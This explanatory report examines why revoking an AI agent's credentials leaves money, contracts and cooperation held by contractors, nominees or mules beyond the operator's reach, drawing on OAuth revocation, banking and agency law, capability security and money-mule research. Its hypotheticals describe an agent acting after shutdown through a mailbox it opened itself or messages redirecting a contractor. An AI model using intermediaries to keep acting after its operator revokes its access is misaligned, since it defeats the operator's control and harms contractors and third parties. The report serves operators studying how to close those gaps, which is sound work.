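# Money mules, nominee accounts and hired people: resources an AI agent can use but does not hold in its own name

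## Accounts, credentials and the names they are held in

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with limited supervision. The person or company that deploys an agent is its operator, and gives it what it needs to act, such as a mailbox, a payment card and logins for suppliers' websites. Each of these depends on a credential, a password, key, token or card that proves to a service that its bearer may act. An operator who wants to stop an agent can cancel its credentials. But some of what an agent uses may be held in another person's name, such as a contractor's bank account, a company with a hired director or a contract that a worker signed. Criminals have long used other people's names this way, and much of what is known about the practice comes from research on fraud and money laundering.

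In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent run a small shop as a trial. The agent hires a carpenter to build shelves for $6,000 and sends her a $2,000 deposit from the company's account. The next morning the company ends the trial. It shuts the agent down, cancels the card, changes the bank password and closes the mailbox, and within the hour the agent can no longer buy anything or send messages. The $2,000 is still in the carpenter's bank account. She can build the shelves, return the money or, if she is dishonest, keep it, and nothing the company cancelled affects which she does. If she owes the money back, the company has to ask for it and, if necessary, sue, as any other customer would.

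Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. Its partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real settings and has since opened a full shop in the city, Andon Market. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, but signed the shop's three-year lease itself, at $7,500 a month. The lease totals $270,000, which makes it the largest known commitment for the shop.

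Luna chose the two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs Inc. fully owned the shop and that Luna drew no salary. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website in the agent's own words, lists a bank account, procurement, email, a phone and hiring among the things Luna can use. Luna also found painters through Yelp, Blooloop reports, and paid them after the job, so they never held money they hadn't earned. A deposit would have put Andon Labs in the same position as the company with the carpenter.

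### How revocation works

An issuer revokes a credential by making it stop working. An operator issues some credentials itself, such as the passwords to its own systems. Others come from a bank or an email provider, and the operator passes them on to the agent. To cancel a payment card, for example, the operator asks the issuing bank to refuse further payments.

Software often gets its access through OAuth 2.0, a technical standard that lets a person or company authorise an application to use a service on their behalf without giving it their password. Instead, an authorization server issues the application tokens, which are strings of characters that represent the authorisation. The application presents an access token with each request to the resource server, which holds the mailbox or account records. When the access token expires, the application uses a refresh token to get a new one.

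*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an application cancels a token it no longer needs. The application sends the token and its own credentials over an encrypted connection to the authorization server's revocation address. The server checks the credentials, then checks that it issued the token to this application. If either check fails, it refuses the request. Otherwise it invalidates the token and returns a success code. It returns the same code if the token was already invalid, since there is nothing left to cancel. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the application must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

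If an agent misbehaves, its operator need not wait for the agent's own software to make this request. According to the standard, whoever gave the authorisation may withdraw it separately, and the authorization server may invalidate tokens without a request if there is a security threat.

A revoked token is supposed to stop working immediately, but Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the invalidation may reach some servers later than others. The design of the access token can cause a longer delay. Some access tokens are only references, which the resource server checks with the authorization server each time the application presents them, so a revoked token fails at the next attempt. Others are self-contained, carrying all the information the resource server needs, so it accepts them without contacting the authorization server. This reduces traffic, but the resource server won't detect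 a revocation unless the two servers have some extra channel between them. The standard requires every implementation to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. An operator may therefore revoke a refresh token successfully while an access token issued a few minutes earlier continues to work.

Short-lived tokens limit this gap. If every access token expires after a time *L*, and the operator revokes the refresh token at time *t*, then the last access token stops working no later than *t* + *L*. With ten-minute tokens and a revocation at noon, the agent is locked out by 12:10, even if no resource server is notified of the revocation. Shorter lifetimes also mean more frequent renewal. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice to each provider's own risk analysis, which is reasonable, since ten more minutes of access to a shop's bank account could do much more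 harm than ten more minutes of access to its opening hours.

Cancelling an agent's credentials only prevents future use. If the agent paid a carpenter's deposit from the company's account while its credentials were valid, cancelling them the next day does not reverse the transfer. The company also cannot revoke the carpenter's access to her own bank account, because her bank issued her login.

### What a bank account is

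In law, a bank account is a debt that the bank owes to the customer named on the account. English law has taken this view since the mid-nineteenth century. Money paid in becomes the bank's property, which it can use as it likes, but it must repay an equal sum when the customer asks.

The US Supreme Court relied on the same idea in a bankruptcy case, *Citizens Bank of Maryland v. Strumpf* (1995, available on FindLaw). A customer who had defaulted on a loan from his bank filed for bankruptcy, which barred the bank from deducting the debt from his checking account without the bankruptcy court's permission. The bank put a temporary hold on part of the account while it asked for that permission, and the customer objected that it had taken control of his property. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that the customer's argument might have had some merit if an account consisted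 of the depositor's money, but it consists only of "a promise to pay, from the bank to the depositor". The bank had therefore taken nothing from him and had only delayed keeping its promise.

When the agent paid the $2,000 deposit, the company's bank came to owe the company $2,000 less, and the carpenter's bank came to owe the carpenter $2,000 more. The carpenter's bank holds no separate money in the company's name and owes the company nothing, so the company has at most a claim against the carpenter.

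A bank takes its orders from the account holder, and courts interpret that duty strictly. In 2018 fraudsters deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 from her account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each of the two transfers, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. She later argued that the bank had a duty to refuse if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded. The UK Supreme Court, in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), held that it had no such duty. If the account is in credit and the contract does not say otherwise, a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction promptly and need not consider whether the payment is wise. The court regarded the question of who should bear the loss from such frauds as one of social policy for regulators, government and Parliament.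 Parliament had by then provided for a reimbursement scheme, but it does not cover international payments.

The judgment treats instructions from a customer's agent (in the legal sense, someone who acts on the customer's behalf) differently. An agent's authority to give payment orders does not include authority to defraud the customer. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is doing so, it must make inquiries before it pays. If it pays without making them and the customer had not in fact authorised the payment, it may not charge the sum to the customer's account. An AI agent that pays from its operator's account looks more like this situation than like Mrs Philipp's, although the court had no such case before it. The distinction makes little difference to the company for money in the carpenter's account, because she is the customer there. The bank will follow her instructions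 unless someone with the power to freeze the account (block money from leaving it) does so.

### What an identity check establishes

Before opening an account, a bank checks the customer's identity, a process often called know-your-customer or KYC. The Harbor Bank of Maryland's *Disclosures* explain that US federal law requires banks to identify anyone opening an account, verify their identity and keep a record. The bank asks for a name, address, date of birth and other identifying information, and may also ask to see a driver's licence.

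If the documents are sound, such a check establishes that a person of that name exists and that the applicant is very probably that person. It gives the bank much less information about how the account will be used afterwards. The carpenter may have opened her account fifteen years before the shop existed. If she now began to receive payments from strangers and forward them on somebody's instructions, the name, address and date of birth in the bank's file would still be correct, but the file would show nothing about the person giving the instructions.

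An AI agent has no date of birth or driver's licence, so it cannot pass an identity check that requires them as itself. A bank account that an agent uses will be in the name of its operator, another person or company, or a person who does not exist.

### Holder, controller and beneficial owner

This report distinguishes three roles. The holder is the person or company in whose name an account, contract or asset stands. The controller is whoever actually decides what the holder does with it. The beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset, even if the register names someone else. For most people's bank accounts, one person fills all three roles, which is why ordinary speech has the single word "owner". The roles can also be split between two or three parties, and honest families and schools use every possible arrangement.

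| Everyday arrangement | Holder | Controller | Beneficial owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse spends her wages from her own account | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| An aunt keeps her nephew's inheritance in her account and decides what to spend on his schooling | Aunt | Aunt | Nephew |
| A daughter pays her elderly father's bills from his account, with his permission | Father | Daughter | Father |
| A man working abroad keeps his savings in his sister's account and tells her what to pay | Sister | Brother | Brother |
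| A teacher collects money for a school trip in her own account, and the head teacher decides how to spend it for the parents | Teacher | Head teacher | Parents |

Regulators define the last of these roles more broadly than the table does. Thomson Reuters' *Beneficial owner* defines the term to cover the natural persons who ultimately own or control a customer, and also the natural person on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. In a trust, an arrangement in which one person looks after property for another, the definition covers the person who set up the trust, the trustees and the beneficiaries, so that nobody is left out. If the aunt were a formal trustee, she and her nephew would both count as beneficial owners. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tightened its rules in March 2022. FATF's *Guidance on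 Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) is meant to help countries give their authorities adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners.

Under the Thomson Reuters definition, only a natural person (a human being) can be an ultimate beneficial owner, so an AI agent can be a controller but never a beneficial owner. At Andon Market, Andon Labs holds the lease, Luna controls the shop day to day, and the beneficial owners must be whichever people ultimately own or control Andon Labs. A form that asked who has ultimate control of the shop could truthfully name those people, because they can take the card back whenever they like. The form would be harder to fill in if an agent were giving instructions to a holder the agent's operator had never heard of.

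### Intermediaries and fictitious holders

A holder who acts for a controller is an intermediary. The sister in the table is one, and so are three kinds of people an agent or a criminal might use.

A money mule is a person who, knowingly or not, moves the proceeds of crime through their own accounts. To the bank, the mule is an ordinary customer who passed the identity check and personally orders the payments.

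A nominee is someone listed in a company's records as a director or shareholder who acts on another person's instructions. This is often lawful, but anyone who reads only those records will think the nominee is in charge.

A hired person does a job for pay and may come to hold money, goods, keys or a contract in their own name while doing it. The carpenter is a hired person, and she became an intermediary when she accepted money to spend on the shop's shelves.

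With a synthetic identity, by contrast, the account holder is a fictitious person assembled from real and invented personal data. Someone controls the account, but there is no real holder who could change their mind, answer a letter from the bank or appear in court.

An operator can check which resources of any agent it deploys would stop working if the operator revoked everything it had issued. Luna's card and mailbox would stop within minutes or hours. Revocation would not end the lease or the two jobs, but Andon Labs is a party to those contracts and can end them on whatever terms they allow. Neither method would work for the carpenter's $2,000, because the company did not issue her account and has no contract with her bank.

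## Why revoking an agent's credentials does not close accounts in other people's names

An operator can predict how revocation will affect a resource by asking who issued access to it, who holds it, who can direct it, and who can disable it so that nobody can use it. Directing a resource means deciding what happens to it, whether by giving orders to a bank or by asking someone who does. The answer to any of these questions may include several people or companies.

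A company can direct payments from its own bank account, ask the bank to block them, and have the bank issue or cancel logins. An AI agent with one of those logins can direct payments too, but it loses that ability when the company has the login cancelled. An agent can also direct payments from a contractor's account if the contractor does what it asks. The company issued no access in that case, so it has nothing to cancel. Revocation stops an agent from directing payments from an account only where the company issued the access or can have the issuer withdraw it.

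### A shop agent with $10,000

Suppose a company gives its shop agent $10,000 to put on a launch evening. The agent keeps $6,000 in the company's bank account, where it can spend the money with a login and a card. It advances $2,500 to contractor A, a sign-maker, for materials, and agrees to pay her another $500 when she delivers the displays. It sends the remaining $1,500 to contractor B, an event organiser, who uses it as the deposit on a hall he books in his own name.

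| Resource | Who issued access | Holder | Who can direct it | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 in the company's account | The company, through its bank | The company | The company; the agent, by login and card | The company; its bank; a court |
| $2,500 advance | A's bank, to A | A | A; the agent, if A does what it asks | A; her bank; a court |
| $1,500 hall deposit | The hall, to B | B | B; the agent, if B does what it asks | B; the hall, under its terms; a court |

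Revocation removes only the agent's entry in the first row of this table, so the agent can no longer spend the $6,000. Of the other $4,000, $2,500 stays in A's bank account and $1,500 stays with the hall as a deposit on a booking it will honour for B. The company hasn't necessarily lost this money, since it may still get its displays and its evening. To get the $2,500 advance back, it has to ask A, as with the carpenter's deposit. To get the hall deposit back, it has to ask B to ask the hall, which has never dealt with the company, and B will get back only what the hall's cancellation terms allow.

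Disabling a resource does not recover it. If A's bank froze her account, the $2,500 would stay in it, and A could not buy the materials for the displays either.

### Permission and authority

Object-capability security, an approach in computer science, offers a precise way to describe an agent that has no access of its own but can act through someone who does. In this approach, a program can use a file or another program only if it holds a reference to it, called a capability. In his thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), the computer scientist Mark Miller distinguishes a program's permissions, which are the things it may do to whatever it can access directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs it may communicate with.

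Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a system file. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. But if Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text he sends, then Bob can control what the file contains. Alice acts as his proxy, so Bob has authority to write to the file although no permission list grants him access. Miller and Shapiro had drawn the same distinction between permission and authority in *Paradigm Regained* in 2003, using an example where Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies.

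Bob's authority rests on three conditions. He must be able to reach Alice, Alice must have permission to write to the file, and Alice must choose to do what he asks. If any one of them fails, so does his authority. The shop agent's influence over the $2,500 has the same structure, and each condition has its own remedy:

- The agent must be able to reach A. The company can close the agent's mailbox, which removes one route to her.
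- A's bank must carry out A's orders. The bank, the police or a court can freeze her account.
- A must be willing to do what the agent asks. The company can tell her that the agent no longer acts for it.

Revocation affects only the first condition, and only for the routes that the operator issued. If the agent has a free email account that it opened itself, or an account on a website where tradespeople find work, it can still write to A after the operator closes the agent's company mailbox.

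Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority: "Permission is relative to a frame of reference. Authority is invariant." A permission exists within a particular system of rules. A has no permissions in the company's access system, but she has every permission over her own account in her bank's system. An auditor who inspected the company's system after revocation would correctly find that the agent had no permissions left, but that finding would not cover what the agent could still bring about by writing to A.

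### How much an agent can still affect

Miller also considers how to determine whether Bob could ever reach a resource, the same question an operator faces after revocation. Checking Bob's current permissions is easy, but Miller classes it as unsafe because it misses indirect access. Calculating exactly what Bob could eventually reach is intractable because it depends on how every program between him and the resource will behave. The practical option is to calculate a larger set that is certain to include everything Bob could reach.

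One such set, the topology-based bound, counts every path along which a request could travel, as if everyone on the path would cooperate. It is easy to calculate and never misses a danger, but it includes many paths that nobody would in fact use. The behaviour-based bound uses what is known about some of the participants to rule paths out. If *EA* stands for Bob's eventual authority, *BA* for the behaviour-based bound and *TA* for the topology-based one, then

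*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later gave these informal ideas formal definitions in a small programming calculus.

After revocation, the agent's permissions cover $0. The topology-based bound is $4,000, because the agent might still reach both contractors and both might obey. If the company knows that A takes instructions about money only by telephone from its finance manager, it can rule out the path through A, and the behaviour-based bound falls to $1,500. The true figure is between $0 and $1,500, provided the company is right about A.

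These bounds are less reliable for people than for programs. In the object-capability model, as Miller and Shapiro explain, all access must derive from earlier access, so two groups of programs with no connection between them can never become connected. But people can contact each other without a prior connection, for example by calling a sign-maker whose number is on her van. The $4,000 bound also covers only the contractors the company knows about, so it would be too low if the agent had paid a third person and the company had missed the payment.

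### What revocation needs in order to work

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) show in *Capability Myths Demolished* how to make a capability useless even though nobody can take it away from the program that holds it. Capabilities had a reputation for being impossible to revoke for that reason. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a third program, Carol, for a limited time. She creates two linked forwarders and gives Bob the first instead of a direct reference to Carol. Anything he sends to it passes through the second to Carol. Alice keeps control of the second, and when she tells it to stop, it drops its connection to Carol and Bob can no longer reach her. If Bob has passed his reference to a fourth program, Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, even if Alice doesn't know about Ted.

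The method works because every request has to pass through something Alice kept. A payment card is similar, because the issuing bank has to approve each purchase. If the agent had given B the card number to pay for the hall in instalments, cancelling the card would ordinarily stop B's later payments as well as the agent's.

The company has no such second chance once the $2,500 is in A's account, because she can spend it without any request passing through the company or its bank. Miller and colleagues compare this kind of access to a key that people can freely copy and hand on, and they accept that revocation fails in a world of such keys. Unlike a key, the money can be used only once, so the sum advanced limits the company's direct loss, and a cap on advances would limit it further.

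### Three outcomes

After revocation, one of three things can happen to a resource.

It may stop, as the $6,000 does. The money is still in the company's account, but the agent can't touch it.

The holder may choose to keep using the account. A has the same choices the carpenter had with her deposit. What A does with the $2,500 depends on her honesty, her other work and what she thinks she owes.

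The arrangement may also continue under somebody else's direction. Suppose that a week later B receives a message from an address he doesn't recognise. The sender mentions the launch, the name of the hall and the exact deposit, explains that the shop has changed its email provider, and asks him to transfer the booking to another firm. B has never met his client and has always recognised it by its messages. This one looks like the others, so he transfers the booking. The sender might be the agent, if it is still running and has a mailbox that the company did not issue, but might equally be a former employee or a stranger who has read the correspondence.

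Shutting down the agent's software would exclude the first of these senders but not the other two. Revoking credentials and shutting down the software are separate steps, and an operator that takes only one may wrongly believe it has done both.

B is open to this because he identifies his client by messages alone. A bank that receives a card payment checks a credential, which the company can cancel. B relies only on knowing how the shop writes and what it has ordered, and no issuer can cancel what other people know. Miller's thesis describes two imposter problems that a safer channel must solve: the sender needs to know that the message will reach the right recipient, and the recipient needs to know that the sender has a right to send it. In the protocol he describes, the recipient's computer must prove its identity with a cryptographic key before the sender's computer discloses a long random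 number that identifies the program it wants to reach. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular belief that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use it. An ordinary email to an event organiser includes neither check.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that users issue an AI agent with a verifiable record of whom it represents and what it may do, built on the same family of standards as the OAuth tokens that applications already use. Third parties could then confirm automatically that an agent's authorisation was genuine, and B could refuse any instruction that arrived without a valid record. The paper also warns that where an outside party has to enforce the limits, that party's reliability becomes a critical point of failure. A large supplier might build the check into its ordering system, but a self-employed organiser who answers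 messages on his phone between jobs might never check the record.

### Contracts and apparent authority

The company also has legal obligations that don't depend on the agent's access. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a draft article by the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, contains the usual rule for a contract made through a representative. If the representative discloses whom it acts for and has or appears to have authority, the contract is between the party it represents and the third party. A knew that she was working for the company, so her contract is with the company. Removing the agent doesn't end that contract, so she still has to deliver the displays and the company still has to pay her $500 when she does.

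The hall is in a different position because B booked in his own name. A third party that doesn't know a person is acting for someone else may hold that person to the contract, so the hall will expect B to pay the balance and will take his instructions about the date. Whether B can recover the balance from the company depends on what he agreed with the agent.

Revocation may also fail to prevent new obligations. Lawyers, unlike Miller, use "authority" to mean the power to change another person's legal position, for example by making a contract for them. In US law, the person who gives this power is the principal and the one who receives it is the agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary of the American rules, though courts can depart from it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines two kinds of authority. An agent has actual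 authority when it reasonably believes, because of what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out that both depend on a reasonable belief but differ in whose belief it is.

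A principal can end an agent's actual authority by telling the agent, and under section 3.10 of the Restatement the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Because the third party may not know about the revocation, section 3.11 provides that the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

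If the shop's agent were a human manager, he might have ordered displays from A for six weeks through an account on a website for tradespeople, with the company paying every invoice. Suppose the company dismissed him on Monday and cancelled his card and email but overlooked the website account, and on Tuesday he used it to order another $800 of displays. The company would probably have to pay for them, because its earlier payments led A to believe he could order on its behalf and she had no reason to suspect anything had changed. Its exposure would then exceed the money that had left its account before it acted.

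The simplest way to end apparent authority is to tell A that the manager has gone. But apparent authority can also end without notice, because the test in section 3.11 is what A can reasonably believe. If A read in the local paper that the shop had closed, or if the next order came from a new address and asked her to send money abroad, she could hardly claim she reasonably believed the manager still acted for the shop.

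The hall or B would find it harder to hold the company responsible for the stranger's message to B, because the company never represented that the stranger acted for it. Under Section 2.05, however, a person can be liable to a third party who relied to their detriment on a false belief that someone was acting for that person. This applies if the person carelessly caused the belief, or knew of it, knew that others might act on it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A company that learned of messages in its name and warned nobody would therefore be in a weaker position than one that wrote to its contractors the same day.

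Other legal systems have similar rules. Under Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, a statement of principles of international commercial law, a principal cannot plead an agent's lack of authority against a third party if the principal's own conduct led that party to believe, reasonably and in good faith, that the agent had authority. Commonwealth countries usually call this ostensible authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as authority that can arise from the principal's words or conduct towards the third party, without any express grant to the agent.

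To end these appearances, an operator needs to know which of the agent's suppliers to tell. Their names and addresses may be in the mailbox it has just closed, so it should copy them before deleting anything.

### Software that is neither agent nor principal

These rules apply to people and companies, and an AI agent is neither. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one person and another, and a comment to section 1.04 explicitly excludes computer programs. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the comment excludes them because a person, for this purpose, must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A company can do so under the law that creates it, but a program can't, so the Restatement treats a program as an instrumentality, a tool of whoever uses it. Section 3.11, read literally, therefore does not apply to the shop's AI agent, which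 never had authority that could end.

The result for A is much the same, however. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) retells an illustration from the same comment, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer. The dog goes into town with a pack, the shopkeeper fills it, and the owner pays the bill. Then the dog starts going on its own initiative, and the owner refuses to pay for the extra beer. The dog cannot be the owner's agent, but the owner still has to pay because the shopkeeper "had no notice" that the owner hadn't sent the dog on some of its trips.

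An AI agent that places an order after revocation, through an account the operator overlooked, is in roughly the same position as the dog. The operator set up the arrangement and is better placed to warn the supplier than the supplier is to guess, because the supplier cannot tell an authorised order from an unauthorised one. Helms and colleagues describe the question as analogous to apparent authority, since it depends on whether customers reasonably understand that the company has put the software forward to deal with them. The analogy is sound, but it comes from a commentary and an article by practising lawyers. A court might draw the line elsewhere for software that someone has tried to switch off, since the dog's owner had not tried to lock the dog in.

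Treating the software as a tool also removes a defence available to a company with a human agent, that the agent acted outside its authority. According to the Restatement's comment, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for its user as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Mr Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation, a failure to take reasonable care that the information was accurate. The case is therefore not direct authority on contracts. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues for reaching the same result through apparent authority, because a chatbot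 with the company's branding and an official customer-service role gives a customer little reason to check what it tells them.

What a third party can reasonably believe is limited. Helms and colleagues contrast the airline's passenger with a customer who manipulated a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. They see almost no chance that a court would enforce such a bargain. An $800 order for displays from a shop that has bought them before is much easier to believe.

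Powell argues that the law should go further and recognise autonomous systems as persons in agency law, and notes that the Restatement's comment describes programs only as they are "at present". If courts accepted this argument, section 3.11 would apply directly to an AI agent, and the agent's apparent authority would still outlast revocation. Either way, cancelling the agent's credentials would not change A's position until she had reason to know about the cancellation.

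Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the published version of their article, are sceptical about applying rules for human agents to software at all. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to software engineering for the controls. Much online commerce runs through APIs, interfaces through which a company's server accepts or refuses requests from other programs. A server can refuse a request whatever the agent's intentions, and they argue that this may restrain a rogue agent better than the law restrains a rogue employee. This is true of the $6,000, because the bank's server will reject a cancelled login every time. But A and B are people, and no server controls how they respond to the agent's message. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) acknowledges that computer science has given too little theoretical attention to the third parties who deal with an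 agent, although they are central to agency law.

### Whether intermediaries simply stop

This may matter little in practice, because revocation could stop intermediaries indirectly within a few days. Most people who work for a client stop when the messages and money stop, and an agent without credentials can't send either from its operator's accounts.

People hired for short, paid, one-off tasks will largely stop working once the agent loses its credentials. Someone who is paid $40 after an afternoon of delivering leaflets has no reason to deliver more when nobody orders them. He holds nothing of the company's, and each further job would need a new instruction and a new promise of pay. The painters Luna found for Andon Market, who were paid after the job, were in this position. Even a convincing message from a stranger would achieve little, since the worker would expect money before doing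 anything expensive.

A job already under way can continue after the agent's credentials are revoked. A sign-maker with two weeks' work ahead of her doesn't expect to hear from her client every day, so she may not notice the silence until she delivers. Meanwhile, she buys materials and turns down other work because she has a contract. The company could owe her for displays it no longer wants, even though nobody has messaged her since the revocation.

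Ending a holder's pay also doesn't bring back money the holder already has. Suppose A has $300 worth of work left to do and expects $500 on delivery. While she is sure of being paid, finishing gains her $200. If she hears that the client has vanished and puts the chance of payment at *p*, finishing is worth 500*p* − 300 dollars, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. Below that she does better to stop, leaving aside her reputation and her legal duty to finish. The objection is right that she will stop work, but whatever she hasn't spent of the $2,500 is still in her account. A money mule likewise still has whatever was in his account when the instructions ended, whether he stayed involved for one transfer or twenty.

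Some arrangements continue without further messages from the agent. A standing order is an account holder's instruction to a bank to make the same payment at regular intervals until further notice. If A had used her $2,500 to pay by standing order for a storage unit for the displays, at $250 a month, the payments could continue for ten months after the agent's last message. The bank would make them on A's instruction, and she might forget about them. Similarly, the hall will keep the evening free for B because it has his deposit, and a web host that has received a year's fee will keep a site online for that year even if the customer who ordered it no longer exists.

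Some holders keep the money, which is easier when the agent has gone silent and nobody is asking for the displays. If the money was an ordinary advance, the company usually has only a claim against A, which is worth little if she has spent the money and owns nothing else. If she had held the $2,500 on trust, as some nominees hold shares, the company could claim the money itself, but her bank would still follow her instructions until someone froze the account.

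## Money mules: people who move funds through their own accounts

Contractor A received her $2,500 for honest work. She would have been a money mule if the money had come from a fraud and she had forwarded it on someone's instructions. Researchers and police know far more about mules than about people who hold money for an AI agent. Research on mules is therefore the best available evidence on why people let someone else direct their bank accounts, how long they go along with it and how quickly the money moves on.

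A mule's involvement usually has four stages. A recruiter asks someone for a favour or offers them work. Money arrives in that person's account, often directly from a fraud victim. The person sends it on, withdraws it in cash or spends it as the recruiter directs, sometimes keeping a share. The involvement ends when the recruiter stops making contact, the mule refuses to continue, or a bank or the police intervene.

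### What mules know

Mules differ in how much they know about what they are doing. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company Ipsos for the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry), sets out four categories: the FBI's "complicit", "witting" and "unwitting", and the Home Office's addition, "unknowing".

| Term | What the account holder knows | Invented example |
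|---|---|---|
| Complicit | Knows the money is illegal and takes part anyway | A man opens an account to receive the proceeds of a fraud for a fee |
| Witting | Suspects a crime or ignores obvious warning signs | A student wonders why her employer needs her account, but keeps forwarding the money |
| Unwitting | Does not know that anything illegal is happening | A bookkeeper forwards "client payments" to a manager he has never met |
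| Unknowing | Does not know that anyone is using the account | A thief gets into a pensioner's account with her stolen personal data |

An unknowing mule isn't obeying anyone, so that case belongs with stolen identities. People can also move between categories; for example, the bookkeeper becomes a witting mule if he grows suspicious after the third payment but still forwards the fourth.

Professionals disagree about which mules are victims and which are offenders. Support organisations told Jeffreson and colleagues that they treat mules who did not know where the money came from as victims, even if they profited. Police and bank staff gave more weight to what the person understood, and said that even an unwitting mule has broken the law. A mule may therefore receive help from a charity while the bank closes her account.

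Many people would not recognise money muling as a crime. In March 2024 Ipsos gave 2,233 UK adults three invented stories about it, and only 18% identified all three as illegal. In one story, a woman's new employer tells her to open a personal account for its business transactions. 41% of respondents thought this was illegal, 30% thought it was legal, and most of the rest did not know.

### The Home Office and Ipsos study

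Ipsos limited its main survey to people who showed some willingness to move money when asked about hypothetical situations. Of the 208 people who completed the survey between December 2024 and May 2025, 99 reported having acted as mules. They described 251 activities, and most of the study's figures are percentages of those activities, not of people.

The researchers also interviewed nine former mules and 11 professionals: four from law enforcement, five from support organisations and two from banks. Finding the mules was difficult. The team started with 159 contacts, heard back from 73 and screened 41. The study excluded anyone under 18, anyone still moving money and anyone facing prosecution for it. All nine mules had been unwitting, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who knowingly sell the use of their accounts.

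The survey does not represent all British mules, and nobody knows their ages, incomes or backgrounds well enough to check whether a sample does. Its figures also depend on what respondents reported. A person who moves money as a favour often cannot tell where it came from, so some of the 251 activities may have been innocent.

### Who asks, and how

A friend, relative or romantic partner of the respondent made the request in 201 of the 251 activities, or 80%. Friends accounted for 51% of all activities, relatives for 15% and romantic partners for 14%. Acquaintances and strangers accounted for 10% each, and the strangers included people whom someone else had introduced.

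The friends and partners in these figures include people the respondent knew only online, so the figures do not show that most recruitment happens face to face. Only 18% of activities began by word of mouth. Emails accounted for 29%, texts and messaging apps for 24%, and advertisements, social media posts and direct messages for most of the rest. One interviewee trusted an influencer they had followed for a long time and felt they knew personally. The study shows that people can trust a contact enough to move money for them without ever meeting them, but it has no category for software, so it provides no direct evidence on whether people would trust an AI agent in the same way.

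The hiring process led interviewees to trust fake job offers. One attended a job interview and received a formal offer letter. Another checked the employer and found nothing suspicious, because the recruiters had copied a real company's website. A third looked up what contractors were and how they were usually paid, but did not check whether the company was genuine.

Hardship was more common among the mules than among respondents who were willing to move money but had not done so. Over the previous five years, 51% of the mules had been under severe financial stress, compared with 34% of the other group. 58% had experienced loneliness or isolation, compared with 47%, and 60% had been victims of fraud, compared with 38%. Because both groups had expressed willingness, this comparison is better than one with the general public, but it doesn't show that the hardship came first. Muling can leave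 people in debt and without a bank account, and some respondents may have counted the muling itself as the fraud.

Recruiters also approach many people who never become mules. The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026) reports that almost half of young adults in Ireland have been approached by people wanting to use their accounts to transfer money.

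### How recruiters keep people compliant

Most involvement was brief. Of the 251 activities, 91 (36%) were one-off events, and all nine interviewees were involved for less than a month. A recruiter who needs a single transfer has to keep someone's trust only until it is complete, which may take just a few hours.

The interviewees described recruiters who contacted them daily and left only hours or days between the agreement and the first payment. "There was no chance for me to sit back and think about things," one said. Another began with transfers of £20 and received "promotions" as the amounts rose above £1,000. When people hesitated, recruiters first reassured them, sometimes with the help of supposed colleagues, and then tried guilt. Some eventually made threats, and one mule who tried to leave received a picture of their passport and address.

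Payment was not always the reason people moved money. Of all 208 respondents, 32% had moved money as a favour in the past five years, without any financial benefit. One interviewee moved £300,000 in a single transaction and declined the payment offered. Cutting off pay will stop a person who delivers leaflets for $40, but not someone who thinks they are helping a friend.

If an intermediary obeys out of trust, an operator who wants that to stop should give them a reason to doubt the requests. Some interviewees left when the recruiter's behaviour contradicted earlier promises, or when friends and relatives helped them see that something was wrong. This evidence comes from very few people, but it supports warning contractors directly as well as closing the agent's mailbox. A warning is less likely to work when the mule is afraid. One interviewee's abusive partner had recruited her and cut her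 off from people she knew, and she stopped only when she fled the relationship.

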